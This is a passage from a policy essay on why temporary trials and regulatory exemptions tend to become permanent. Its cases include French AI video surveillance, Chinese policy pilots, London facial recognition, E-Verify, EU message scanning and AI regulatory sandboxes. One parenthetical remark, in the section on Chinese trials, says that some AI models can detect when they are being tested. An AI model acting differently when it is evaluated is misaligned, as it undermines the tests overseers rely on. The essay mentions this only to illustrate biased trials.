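The case for continuing starts with the first trial's defects. It lasted less than a year in practice, most deployments took only a few days, and heavy policing obscured any contribution from the software. Performance improved as staff learned to set it up, and RATP said it had halved the time between an alert and a response. The evaluation committee found no breach of fundamental rights in the system's design or use, and the CNIL told senators that its inspections had found the software being used only to detect permitted types of event. On this view, stopping in 2025 would have wasted the experience just as it was becoming useful, whereas longer use in ordinary places would show whether the software helps when fewer police are present.

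La Quadrature calls the process a strategy of small steps. It argues that the word "experimental" conceals a lasting system and prevents a real public debate about whether to have one. It also points out that officials have interpreted serious risk broadly, authorising the software for Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. It expects the surveillance to become almost permanent, because the authorisations are renewable and the ministerial list could include buildings in any city.

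Some evidence supported this suspicion before the first camera was switched on. In June 2023, weeks after the trial became law, the Senate passed a bill that would have made algorithmic video analysis generally available. In a 2019 paper on facial recognition, the CNIL had also warned against experiments whose aim or effect was to accustom people to intrusive surveillance. The RIPOST text creates further trials, one of which will let road operators, for five years, analyse images from cameras on their vehicles.

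The critics' case is strongest on the trial's length and locations. If the trial runs to its new end date, it will finish more than seven and a half years after the 2023 law, and it now covers places where nothing unusual is happening. The limits on what the software may do have held up fairly well so far, however. The RIPOST text keeps the ban on facial recognition and does not allow searches by clothing. A deputy tried to use the bill to legalise software like Veesion's in supermarkets, but the joint committee of the two chambers rejected the proposal. La Quadrature says shops widely use such software anyway.

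A longer trial could still be a genuine test if someone measured the events the software missed and compared similar places with and without it. In September 2026, La Quadrature was asking whether the evaluation committee would continue and which companies would supply the software.

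## What makes a trial a real test

A government can learn from a trial only if a bad technology would do worse in it than a good one. Suppose ministers think a new system is as likely to be useful as useless. If officials would declare the trial a success 95 percent of the time for a useful system and 85 percent of the time for a useless one, a success should raise the ministers' confidence that the system is useful from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. If the two figures were 90 and 20 percent, a success should raise it to about 82 percent.

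How much a trial can teach depends mainly on five choices, and each of them can tilt the result towards continuing.

| Choice | How it can favour continuing | How it could expose a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Officials pick places with good conditions or keen staff | Officials pick sites at random, or include difficult ones |
| Measure of success | Users count alerts or arrests and ignore what the system missed | Officials fix a measure in advance that fits the purpose of the system |
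| Comparison group | The system gets credit for things that would have happened anyway | Evaluators compare similar places without it, or periods with it switched off |
| Evaluator | The organisation that wants the system also judges it | Someone with full access to the data and no stake in the result judges it |
| Decision rule | Any result short of a disaster leads to another term | Officials write down beforehand which results would end the trial |

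In France's camera trial, for example, nobody systematically counted the events that the software missed.

### Chinese trials in favourable places

China's central government often tries out a policy in a few provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020, including trials of carbon trading and farm insurance. For each one, they compared income per person in the year before the experiment between places that took part and places that did not.

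In 80.7 percent of the experiments, the places that took part were richer on average than those that did not. In about half of all the experiments, the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. Yet the commission that oversees many of the trials says sites should be "fairly representative".

Wang and Yang estimate that incentives such as local leaders' career prospects and ministers' ties to particular provinces account for nearly half of the bias towards richer places. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3 percent more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one had no such advantage. Leaders with more to gain from a promotion took part in more experiments. Ministries also assigned 28.8 percent more experiments to a province when someone who had worked there became minister.

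Local governments also tried harder than usual during a trial. They spent about 5 percent more on the policy area concerned, but other local governments did not do the same when the policy went national. (Tests of AI have a related problem, since some models can detect that they are being tested.)

The effect of a policy on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller in the rest of the country than at the trial sites. The central government did not fully correct for this gap. When a county's income from land sales doubled because of a windfall unrelated to the policy on trial, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A comparison with counties that had a similar windfall but no trial would have shown that the policy did not cause the gain. Wang and Yang (2025) reach the same main conclusions in *Policy Experimentation in China*, the version published in the *Journal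 of Political Economy*.

Choosing favourable sites can still make sense. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) points out that the central government also uses experiments to get local officials to work out how to carry out a policy, so it may want capable places to go first. Wang and Yang looked for signs of this, but found that the bias towards favourable sites was slightly weaker in complex experiments, where good administrators should matter most. In any case, working out the practical details in a rich city provides little evidence about how the policy will do in a poor county.

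A reform of county finances shows how much the choice of sites can change a trial's result. Over about a decade, more than 1,100 counties gained more control over their budgets. The first counties were much richer than the rest, and richer counties did well under the reform. Later rounds brought in poorer counties, whose economies did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform would have had a net effect of about zero nationwide. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without adopting the reform nationally.

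The choice of sites can matter even more. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) estimates that the benefits to migrants in Bangladesh under the worst combination of trial sites were about 13 percent of those under the best.

Even so, about 46 percent of the Chinese experiments never became national policy, so a trial in favourable places can still end in rejection. Officials rarely cancelled an experiment explicitly, though, and usually stopped adding sites instead. This limits a policy's spread but can leave it running where it was tried.

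### Facial recognition in London

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police carried out ten trial deployments of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six, which researchers watched from the control room and the street. The system produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse.

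| What happened to the match | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers did not believe it | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was correct | 8 |

Only 19 percent of the matches were verifiably correct, or 36 percent of those that led to a stop. With so few matches, the system's long-run rate of verifiably correct matches, out of all matches, could plausibly have been from about 10 to 33 percent.

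The police preferred to divide the false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations can be right. If 30,000 people walk past a camera and it raises 30 false alerts and eight correct ones, one passer-by in 1,000 sets off a false alert, but about four in five alerts are wrong. The police figure is useful to someone wondering how likely they are to be flagged by mistake, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

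Neither figure measures whether the cameras help the police. Fussey and Murray found that the trials focused on technical performance and had no clear plan to assess how useful the technology was. To learn that, the police would have needed to know how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed, and how many of the eight they would have found without the cameras.

It was also unclear whom the police were looking for. The watchlists included "wanted" people, which could mean anyone from a person wanted by a court to someone the police wanted to question. Some records were out of date, so the system flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for lesser ones. If the police count such an arrest as a success, they are no longer measuring whether the cameras serve their stated purpose.

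Running the trials during real police operations caused another problem. A researcher should treat someone who avoids the cameras as having declined to take part, but a police officer may find the same behaviour suspicious. Other trials had avoided this, in Berlin by using a watchlist of volunteers and in some American trials by not having police act on the alerts.

Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the London trials unlawful, mainly because no law explicitly authorised them. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, writes that the police declined to respond to a draft of Fussey and Murray's report, but attacked the findings after publication and called the report's tone negative and unbalanced. Thompson also writes that the force commissioned the report, while the report states that it was independent and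 had outside funding.

The evaluators were independent, but they had no say in what happened after the trial. In January 2020 the force announced that it would start using live facial recognition in regular operations. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten new camera vans for seven other forces, and in January 2026 it said it would increase the number to 50 and make them available to every force in England and Wales.

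The technology has become much more accurate since the trials. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false, and more than 900 arrests. Critics who in 2019 had relied mainly on the error rate lost much of their case. The arrests suggest that the cameras are useful, but the figure does not show how many of those people the police would have caught without them. The legal question also remained unresolved after the trials. In December 2025, almost six years after regular use began, the Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for facial recognition.

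### An American pilot that kept growing

In 1996 the US Congress created three pilot programmes to let employers check electronically whether new workers were allowed to work in the country. One of them, the Basic Pilot, began in November 1997 in a few states with large numbers of unauthorised immigrants. It compared workers' details with government records and was due to end after four years. Congress had extended it 22 times by March 2018, according to the laws listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification*. It was still running in 2026 under the name E-Verify.

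| Date | Employers enrolled |
|---|---|
| January 2006 | 5,272 |
| March 2012 | 345,467 |
| April 2018 | 779,722 |
| June 2025 | Nearly 1.4 million |

The last figure, about 14 percent of American employers, comes from the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*. The programme became available nationwide in 2004. Federal agencies had to use it to check new staff from 2007, and many federal contractors had to do so from 2009. Lawmakers in 21 states have required or expanded its use. The pilot's end date did not stop this expansion, because Congress moved the date while other laws and regulations widened the programme's use.

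Congress had plenty of evidence to consider, including independent evaluations published from 2002 onwards, which found both strengths and weaknesses. Most people whom E-Verify finally rejected were not allowed to work, and more than 90 percent of the employers surveyed thought it was effective. However, E-Verify can confirm that a document is genuine but not that it belongs to the person presenting it, so unauthorised workers can pass by using someone else's papers. The Migration Policy Institute still considered this a glaring problem in 2025.

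Congress could reasonably have kept E-Verify on this evidence, but its extensions did not depend on it. Many were part of spending laws, and some lasted only five days. A member who wanted to end the pilot would often have had to vote against funding much of the government. Congress still let the other two pilots end in 2003, and every bill to make E-Verify compulsory nationwide has failed, partly because business groups opposed it.

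E-Verify did lapse briefly. It went offline on 1 October 2025 because its funding and legal authority had both run out, according to Bloomberg Government's *E-Verify Program Unavailable During Federal Government Shutdown* (2025). It came back late on 7 October, although the government shutdown continued. A lawyer quoted in Maurer's *E-Verify Restored amid Government Shutdown* (2025) could not explain how officials had restored it, and Brightmine's *E-Verify Is Back Online* noted that the source of the money was unclear. Employers had until 14 October to enter everyone they had hired during the outage. When the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed again in February 2026, E-Verify stayed online, according to EB5 Insights' *The Current DHS Shutdown's Impact on Immigration Agencies* (2026).

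### Britain puts the clocks back

In 1968 the British government wanted to keep the clocks an hour ahead of Greenwich Mean Time all year, which meant lighter evenings and darker mornings in winter. After many objections, the home secretary, James Callaghan, agreed to make the change a three-year experiment (Hansard, 1968). Parliament also prepared for the possibility that the change would not continue. In July 1968 members were already discussing how the old summer-time laws should work if they came back into force in October 1971 (Hansard, 1968).

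Before the decision, the government published a review that set out both sides without recommending either. It then gave members a free vote, with no instructions from their parties. Reginald Maudling, now home secretary, opened the debate by explaining that British Standard Time would become permanent if both houses approved an order. If they rejected it, the country would automatically return to the old system (Hansard, 1970).

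The evidence mostly favoured keeping British Standard Time. In a government survey of about 7,000 people, 50 percent preferred it in midwinter and 41 percent wanted to go back. The electricity industry expected to save £100 million in capital spending. Road casualties had fallen, and PACTS's *Lighter Evenings (Experiment) Bill* cites research estimating that the experiment prevented about 2,500 deaths and serious injuries a year.

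But the whole country had changed its clocks at once, so there was no comparison group. Britain had also introduced a legal alcohol limit for drivers in October 1967, which made it hard to tell how much of the fall in casualties came from lighter evenings. Maudling told members that the figures for children were too uncertain to base a decision on.

Opponents felt more strongly than supporters. In Scotland, where winter mornings were especially dark, 61 percent wanted the old system back. Farmers, builders and postmen disliked working in the dark, and newspapers warned of danger to children on their way to school. The House of Commons voted 366 to 81 to end the experiment, according to Retrospect Journal's *What Time is it Mr Willett?* (2025), which attributes the result largely to lobbying.

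Parliament therefore made a real choice, but it may have been the wrong one. A majority of those with an opinion liked the new system, and it may have saved lives. Parliament was able to reject it because ministers were neutral, the people it disadvantaged were organised, and going back required little more than changing the clocks. With police technology, the organised group is usually the one that wants to keep it.

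### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm tested a charge for driving into or out of the inner city on weekdays from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. The city had expanded its bus services the previous August, which helped analysts separate the effects of the buses and the charge. They got a second comparison when the charge ended and much of the traffic came back.

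Before the trial, most residents opposed the charge. In a referendum on 17 September 2006, seven weeks after the trial ended, about 53 percent of voters in the city supported bringing the charge back. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and most voters there opposed it. Many of them drove into the city and would have to pay, so the result depended partly on whose votes counted. The newly elected national government followed the city's vote and made the charge permanent in August 2007.

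Residents may have changed their minds because of what they learned. They saw that the queues were shorter, and some probably found the charge less of a nuisance than they had feared. Or they may have got used to the charge, in which case they might have accepted it just as readily if it had done nothing for traffic.

The timing of the referendum suggests that voters learned from the trial rather than just getting used to the charge. By September, they had gone back to driving for free and had seen the same streets with and without the charge. Removing it should have weakened any effect of habit. However, support kept rising for years after 2007, when people had much less left to learn. That looks more like habituation, though drivers may also have been slow to notice the benefits.

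A city could distinguish learning from habituation by asking residents before a trial what they expect to happen. If residents are learning, those whose fears turn out to be wrong should change their minds most, and support should fall if the results are bad. If support rises by the same amount whatever the results, habituation is the better explanation.

People do not get used to everything. After more than two years of British Standard Time, most Scots still wanted to go back to the old time, because they noticed the darker mornings every winter. Habituation is probably a bigger problem with surveillance, where the harms are hard to notice. Most people who walk past a facial recognition camera never learn whether it works well or what happens to people it flags by mistake. If they become more comfortable with the cameras, it may only be because nothing has happened to them personally.

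### How a trial could produce a "no"

The decision to expand has to remain open until the results are known. About 31 percent of the Chinese experiments had a timetable for national adoption before they began. Of these, 62 percent became national policy, compared with 36 percent of the others. Both figures seem to count unfinished experiments as not adopted. Governments may set timetables for policies they already have good reason to trust, so the timetable may not have caused the difference. Still, a team that already knows the launch date has little reason to look for problems.

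Whoever authorises the trial should write down what result would end it, and what will happen if the evidence is unclear. Ending every inconclusive trial would sometimes mean abandoning a useful technology, especially if the trial was short. A reasonable compromise is to allow one extension with better measurement but no new sites or users. E-Verify grew from a few thousand employers to more than a million while it was officially temporary, and each new employer made ending it more disruptive.

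The evaluator needs access to the raw data, the right to publish and a budget that does not depend on the result. Someone also has to be obliged to act on the findings, and in London no one was. It helps if the decision-makers have not publicly committed themselves to the technology. British ministers could let MPs reject British Standard Time in 1970 partly because the previous government had introduced it.

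A pause before the decision, as in Stockholm, lets people see what they would lose and shows whether stopping is practical. Pausing a system that protects people from immediate danger would be a bad idea, but a city can usually manage for a few weeks without cameras it has only just started using.

For facial recognition, a police force could plan 40 similar operations and choose 20 at random to use the cameras. Volunteers on a separate test watchlist could walk past the cameras so that researchers could count how many the system missed. Before starting, the force would decide how many additional arrests for serious offences would justify the cost and the intrusion, and check that 40 operations were enough to detect that difference. If the operations with cameras did not produce that many additional arrests, the permission would end and the force would return the camera vans.

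## Temporary exemptions from rules, and AI sandboxes

Officials have to stop using a temporary power when it expires, whereas a firm whose temporary exemption expires can usually carry on if it obeys the rule it had been excused from. Firms may still find this hard to accept, because by then they have designed products, set prices and raised money on the assumption that the rule won't apply. They can tell legislators what the change would cost them, while the people the rule would protect may not know about the exemption.

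The effect of an exemption's expiry also depends on whether the rule already exists. An existing rule applies again the day after the exemption ends. If there is no rule yet, expiry only lets a regulator start writing one, and the firms stay exempt in practice until the regulator finishes.

### Passengers in space

In 2004 the US Congress gave the government authority over the safety of commercial human spaceflight, but the same Act barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. *Human Space Flight*, by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the agency licenses launches and regulates crew training but cannot regulate the safety of the people on board. Passengers instead sign a form accepting the risk. The FAA can still restrict a design or practice that has already killed or seriously injured someone.

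Supporters call the bar a "learning period". Congress has moved its end date at least eight times.

| Law passed | End of the bar |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | December 2012 |
| February 2012 | October 2015 |
| September 2015 | April 2016 |
| November 2015 | October 2023 |
| September 2023 | January 2024 |
| December 2023 | March 2024 |
| March 2024 | May 2024 |
| May 2024 | January 2025 |
| December 2024 | January 2028 |

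The last extension was part of the annual defence bill, as SpaceNews reported.

For most of this period there were few flights to learn from. GAO, the congressional audit office, counted six commercial space operations with people on board from 2018 to 2020, and 32 from 2021 to 2023. No passenger had died by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, though a crew member died in a test flight in 2014.

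A record of 38 flights without a fatal accident is weak evidence of safety. If the flights were independent and equally risky, the chance of a fatal accident could still be as high as one in 13 per flight, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a risk above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without a death, or some 250 years at the 2023 flight rate. A regulator would have to wait far too long for accident statistics, so it has to learn from engineering data and near misses instead.

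Supporters of the bar argue that the industry should agree on voluntary standards before regulation begins. This is reasonable while designs are still changing, and the passengers are few and have accepted the risk in writing. But Congress extended the bar even though a September 2023 report quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024) had found industry and agency "ready to develop and transition to a new safety framework". The FAA had already set up a 25-member committee with companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin to examine possible rules, according to Flying's *FAA Readies to Regulate Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*.

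The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* calls for extending the period by at least eight years. Even if Congress refuses, the FAA cannot propose rules until January 2028, so passengers would fly without them for some time after that.

### The ban on internet access taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 placed a three-year ban on taxes on internet access by American states and cities. A grandfather clause let states that already had such a tax keep it, so fewer governments had an immediate reason to fight the ban. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) lists the main laws that changed the act, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015) adds shorter extensions. The table leaves out a few extensions that lasted only days.

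| Law passed | End of the ban |
|---|---|
| October 1998 | October 2001 |
| November 2001 | November 2003 |
| December 2004 | November 2007 |
| October 2007 | November 2014 |
| September 2014 | December 2014 |
| December 2014 | October 2015 |
| September 2015 | December 2015 |
| December 2015 | October 2016 |
| February 2016 | None |

The ban lapsed twice, for about five weeks in 2001 and for thirteen months from November 2003. Congress backdated the 2004 extension to cover the second gap. A lapse changes little when everybody expects a retroactive renewal, and states had good reason to expect this one, so a state that introduced a new tax during the gap risked having to stop collecting it.

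Congress also expanded the ban as the technology changed. According to the Congressional Research Service, some states had begun taxing broadband over phone lines as a telecommunications service. The 2004 law extended the ban to these connections, and in 2007 Congress amended the definition of internet access again.

Between 2004 and 2007, members of Congress debated whether to extend the ban, make it permanent or let it end (The Tax Adviser, 2015). But a lapse would have led to new taxes on the monthly bills of millions of households, and the longer the ban lasted, the more households had internet access. In *Congress Should End*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities urged Congress to lift the ban so that states could use the revenue for public services. Congress instead made it permanent in a trade enforcement bill that passed the Senate 75 to 20. States with older taxes had to give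 them up by mid-2020.

Making the measure permanent may have been good policy, since cheap internet access has wide benefits. However, it was meant to protect a young industry, and it became permanent after that industry had matured and its success had made the measure harder to remove.

### Scanning private messages in Europe

In the European Union, a temporary exemption lifted a prohibition, so the activity it allowed should have stopped when it expired. Some messaging and webmail companies scan users' messages for child sexual abuse material. Most compare images with a database of digital fingerprints of known material, and some use AI to find new images or adults trying to groom children. In December 2020 a change in telecoms law brought these services under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The EU then passed the exemption so that companies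 could keep scanning while legislators worked on a permanent law.

| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Parliament approves the exemption for three years | 537 to 133 |
| April 2024 | Parliament extends it to 3 April 2026 | 469 to 112 |
| 11 March 2026 | Parliament backs a narrower extension to August 2027 | 458 to 103 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament rejects the proposed extension to 2028 | 228 to 311 |
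| 9 July 2026 | Parliament votes on rejecting the Council's new text | 314 to 276, short of the 360 needed |
| 23 July 2026 | The Council approves a revised text, valid to 3 April 2028 | Written procedure |

The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the full two years with no changes. Parliament wanted tighter limits, and talks failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe (2026). Ten days later Parliament voted the proposal down, as the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records. The exemption expired on 3 April.

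#### The lapse

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap did not stop scanning private messages. In Snap's *Reaffirming Our Commitment to Child Safety* (2026), they said they would "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services. According to heise online's *Chat control*, a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, had said that such scanning was no longer allowed without a legal basis. An industry insider called the legal position cloudy. The companies relied on other grounds, such as the Digital Services Act and their own terms of service, according to Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026).

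Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office had warned of a drastic fall in tips about child abuse. In the months after the lapse, the number it received from the American clearing house that collects companies' reports fell slightly but stayed above 10,000 a month. The office could not establish a concrete link between the fall and the lapse.

Meister concludes that Europe does not need the exemption. The figures do not fully support this, because companies also report material from public posts and stored files, which the ePrivacy rules on messages do not cover. The companies also kept scanning openly, at some legal risk, while pressing for a new law. If Parliament had refused for good and a regulator had started issuing fines, some of them might have stopped. But for almost four months, the exemption's expiry seems to have changed the largest companies' legal position much more than their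 behaviour.

#### The revival

Parliament's March vote closed only its first reading, so the Council could still adopt its own version, which it did on 2 July. A simple majority had been enough to reject the extension in March, but rejection at second reading needed an absolute majority of all members, present or not. On 9 July more members voted to reject the text than to keep it, but they were 46 votes short of the 360 required, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption, which had ended in spring after the March vote, therefore returned in summer.

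Parliament did get the 360 votes for an amendment, so the new regulation does not apply to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Only the sender and the recipient can read a message encrypted this way, so a company could scan it only on a user's device. The amendment excludes that method from the exemption. In the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), France regretted that the wording was very broad but accepted it to avoid further delay.

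The lapse therefore produced a narrower renewal, much as the 2015 lapse of section 215 did in the United States. Opponents won a concession they had failed to get in March, but they did not end the scanning. The new text also made it easier for companies that already used a scanning technology to resume using it. They have eight months to complete a required consultation with data protection authorities, provided they start it within a month.

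#### Evidence that came late

The exemption required companies and governments to report every year. These reports should have made each renewal better informed, but mostly did not. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) found that five companies had submitted data for 2023 and 2024, none using the standard form. The Commission had adopted that form only in November 2024, more than three years after the exemption began. Many governments sent their data late, and some sent none.

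The error rates, for example, do not show which company's system was more accurate, because Google and Meta measured them differently. Google checked flagged images by hand and found that 1.14 percent of those in 2023 were not abuse material. Meta reported 0.32 percent, which it calculated by dividing the items it restored after appeals by all the items it had acted on. Users appealed about 254,500 decisions and won about 11,600 times, or 4.6 percent. If users did not appeal many of Meta's mistakes, its real error rate was higher.

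In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, quotes the Commission's admission that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the exemption was proportionate. Three weeks after publishing its report, the Commission proposed extending the exemption for another two years. It had proposed the first extension in November 2023, shortly before publishing its first evaluation.

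The next report is due in early 2028, 18 months after the new regulation took effect. That leaves about ten weeks before the exemption expires on 3 April, too little time to write, negotiate and pass a different law. The permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022, was still unfinished in autumn 2026. Breyer (2026) reported in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* that talks on 29 September had ended without a deal.

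### Time limits in AI schemes

A regulatory sandbox relaxes some rules for selected firms for a limited time, under supervision. In AI policy, the term covers arrangements ranging from supervised testing with almost every rule still in force to waivers that could last ten years. There have also been proposals to suspend state AI laws for all firms.

| Scheme | Term and renewal | Cap on users | Reporting | Status |
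|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Depends on the project; the authority can extend it | No fixed number | Exit report for each firm; yearly reports by authorities | National sandboxes due by August 2027 |
| EU real-world tests | Six months, plus up to six more | No fixed number | Serious incidents and final results | Part of the AI Act |
| US SANDBOX Act | Two years, renewable four times | No fixed number | Harmful incidents within 72 hours | Introduced in September 2025 |
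| Utah's mitigation agreements | Up to 12 months, plus up to 12 more | Set in each agreement | Set in each agreement | In use since 2024 |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Limited, length undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Proposed in October 2025 |
| US suspension of state AI laws | Ten years in the House version | None | None | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |

#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm in a sandbox agrees on a plan with a national authority and develops or tests its system under supervision. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act. The firm must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the authority gives the firm a report it can use to help show that its system complies.

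The Act also allows firms to test some high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people before the systems go on the market. The people must normally give informed consent, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard what the system decides. If the authority does not respond to a test plan within 30 days, the plan usually counts as approved.

In July 2026 the EU amended the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The deadline for national sandboxes moved from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller companies, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains.

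The same amendments created a larger exemption. The EU postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The change came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. A postponement has no application form, user cap or exit report, and it excuses far more firms than a sandbox could admit. It also gives firms less reason to join a sandbox, since they gain little from protection against fines for breaking duties that do not yet apply.

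#### The United States

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let firms ask the White House's science office for waivers from federal rules that impede an AI product. With four renewals, a waiver could last ten years. If an agency missed its deadline for objecting, it would be presumed to have no objection. The science office would also recommend to Congress each year which of the waived rules to change or repeal permanently. The bill therefore has a regular process for turning waivers into permanent changes, but no comparable process for concluding that a waived rule was needed.

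Utah's scheme is much tighter. A firm signs an agreement with the state's AI office that reduces the penalties or rules it faces, and the agreement must limit the number and type of users. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone in that class. The law behind the scheme was due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027.

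Suspending state AI laws would be a far larger exemption than any of these waivers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators discussed shortening the suspension to five years, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. An attempt to put a similar measure in that year's defence bill also failed. Supporters argued that firms could not follow fifty different sets of rules and that Congress needed time to write a single national set.

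Gersen's formula helps show how much of a compromise ten years would be. With the same discount factor of 0.95, a ten-year suspension that was certain to end would be worth about 40 percent of a permanent one to its supporters. With a 90 percent chance of renewal, it would be worth about 87 percent. Both figures are probably too low for AI, because firms expect the next ten years to matter more than the decades that follow. Congress repeatedly renewed the spaceflight bar and the internet tax ban, so states would have been unwise to count on getting their powers back in 2035.

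#### Britain

The British government's proposed AI Growth Lab would let ministers or regulators temporarily modify rules in areas such as health care and planning, so that firms could test AI products under supervision. Its October 2025 call for evidence suggested that the government could make successful changes permanent more quickly than through ordinary legislation. The scheme would leave some protections in place, including those for fundamental rights and workers. The government still had to decide how long each test would last and who would judge it. Those decisions matter because making changes permanent quickly is useful only if somebody can tell which ones have worked.

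### What earlier sandboxes found

Most of the evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016 and accepted 50 of 146 applications in its first year. Forty-one of those accepted went on to test. The authority reported in 2017 that about 90 percent of the firms in the first group that completed their tests were moving towards a wider launch. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered with similar firms that entered later or not at all, and found that entry was followed by a 15 percent rise in the capital a firm raised.

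These results suggest that sandboxes help firms, probably because investors value a regulator's attention and firms get answers about the rules sooner. They are much weaker evidence about the effects on customers. A harmful product can also launch and attract investment, so a launch rate of 90 percent could mean that the tests were helpful or that they were too easy.

Sandboxes have helped firms and regulators work out what a rule means in practice, which does not require a large test. Spain accepted 12 high-risk AI systems into a pilot in 2025 and drew on the work for guides to complying with the AI Act. Finding out whether a rule prevents harm is harder. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a test with 2,000 users has an 82 percent chance of producing no such case. A small cap on the number of users protects people but makes finding no harm less informative, so a regulator needs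 to raise the cap in stages and keep looking for harm after each increase.

In an example from outside AI, Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox in 2020 for new kinds of legal service, including firms owned by non-lawyers. It extended the scheme from the planned two years to seven. But it later tightened the conditions for taking part, and the number of authorised providers fell from 39 to 11, according to Stanford Law School's *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2025). An overseer can therefore prolong an exemption while narrowing it, if it keeps the power to set conditions and is willing to use it.

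### Learning or lasting deregulation

The case for sandboxes is strongest where a rule predates AI and nobody knows how to apply it. A law that requires a doctor's signature on every repeat prescription may protect patients, or it may only delay their medicine. A limited waiver with medical review can help regulators find out which it does, but if they refuse all waivers, they keep the rule without learning whether it protects patients.

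Critics fear that the waiver will continue after the question it was meant to answer has been settled. The spaceflight and internet tax exemptions support this concern, since both lasted well beyond their first terms and neither depended on a test that it could fail. The European record is more mixed, because legislators let the exemption lapse and then narrowed it. Parliament could do that because it had a veto at first reading and was willing to use it against a popular cause. Under the SANDBOX Act, officials would renew each firm's waiver without such a vote, probably with little publicity, and they would know far less about the product than the firm did.

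An exemption is also easier to end when it covers fewer firms. If one company in a sandbox loses its waiver, its competitors already follow the rule and can show that compliance is possible. If the whole industry is exempt, as in spaceflight, nobody has built a business under the rule, and every firm can say that ending the exemption would be ruinous. Utah's agreements allow a comparison between exempt and non-exempt firms, but a national suspension of state laws would prevent it, because no state could enforce a rule and let the others see how firms coped.

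## What can be withdrawn once an AI system is in use

People come to rely on the AI systems they use, much as firms come to rely on an exemption. When a permission expires, how hard that reliance is to undo depends largely on how far the system has spread and who holds a copy of the model.

### A simple model of the decision

Let *B* be the benefit of allowing the system for another term, *H* the harm it would do in that term, and *S* what users, operators and officials would lose if the deployment ended. A decision-maker who thinks only about the coming term will end the deployment if *H* − *B* is greater than *S*.

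In an invented example, an AI system has a benefit of 10 per user. Officials expected the harm per user to be less than 10, but it turns out to be 14, so the net harm is 4. In a small trial, the burden of stopping is 1 per user, because the old software is still installed and staff remember how to use it. Since 4 is more than 1, the trial ends. In a wide rollout, the burden of stopping is 9 per user, because employers have cancelled the old contracts, moved staff to other jobs and connected more systems to the new one. Since 4 is less than 9, the rollout continues.

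The evidence about the system is the same in both cases. But if the trial has 1,000 users and the rollout has a million, the decision-maker stops a net harm of 4,000 a term in the trial and allows one of 4 million a term in the rollout.

This may be shortsighted. Users bear the loss from stopping once, whereas the net harm recurs every term, so over three terms stopping would cause a loss of 9 and avoid a harm of 12. But a minister who expects to serve one term has little reason to count the other two. The next minister will face the same choice, possibly with a larger loss from stopping.

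Limiting the scale of a deployment can matter more than limiting its duration. Suppose a permission lasts a year, with no limit on the number of users, and the stopping cost rises steadily from 1 to 9 over that year. If the harm becomes clear only after four and a half months, when the stopping cost has passed 4, the decision-maker will let the system continue and will renew the permission when it expires. A three-month term would solve the problem only if three months were long enough for the harm to show. If a cap on users instead keeps the stopping cost at 1, officials can take five years to discover the harm and still end the deployment.

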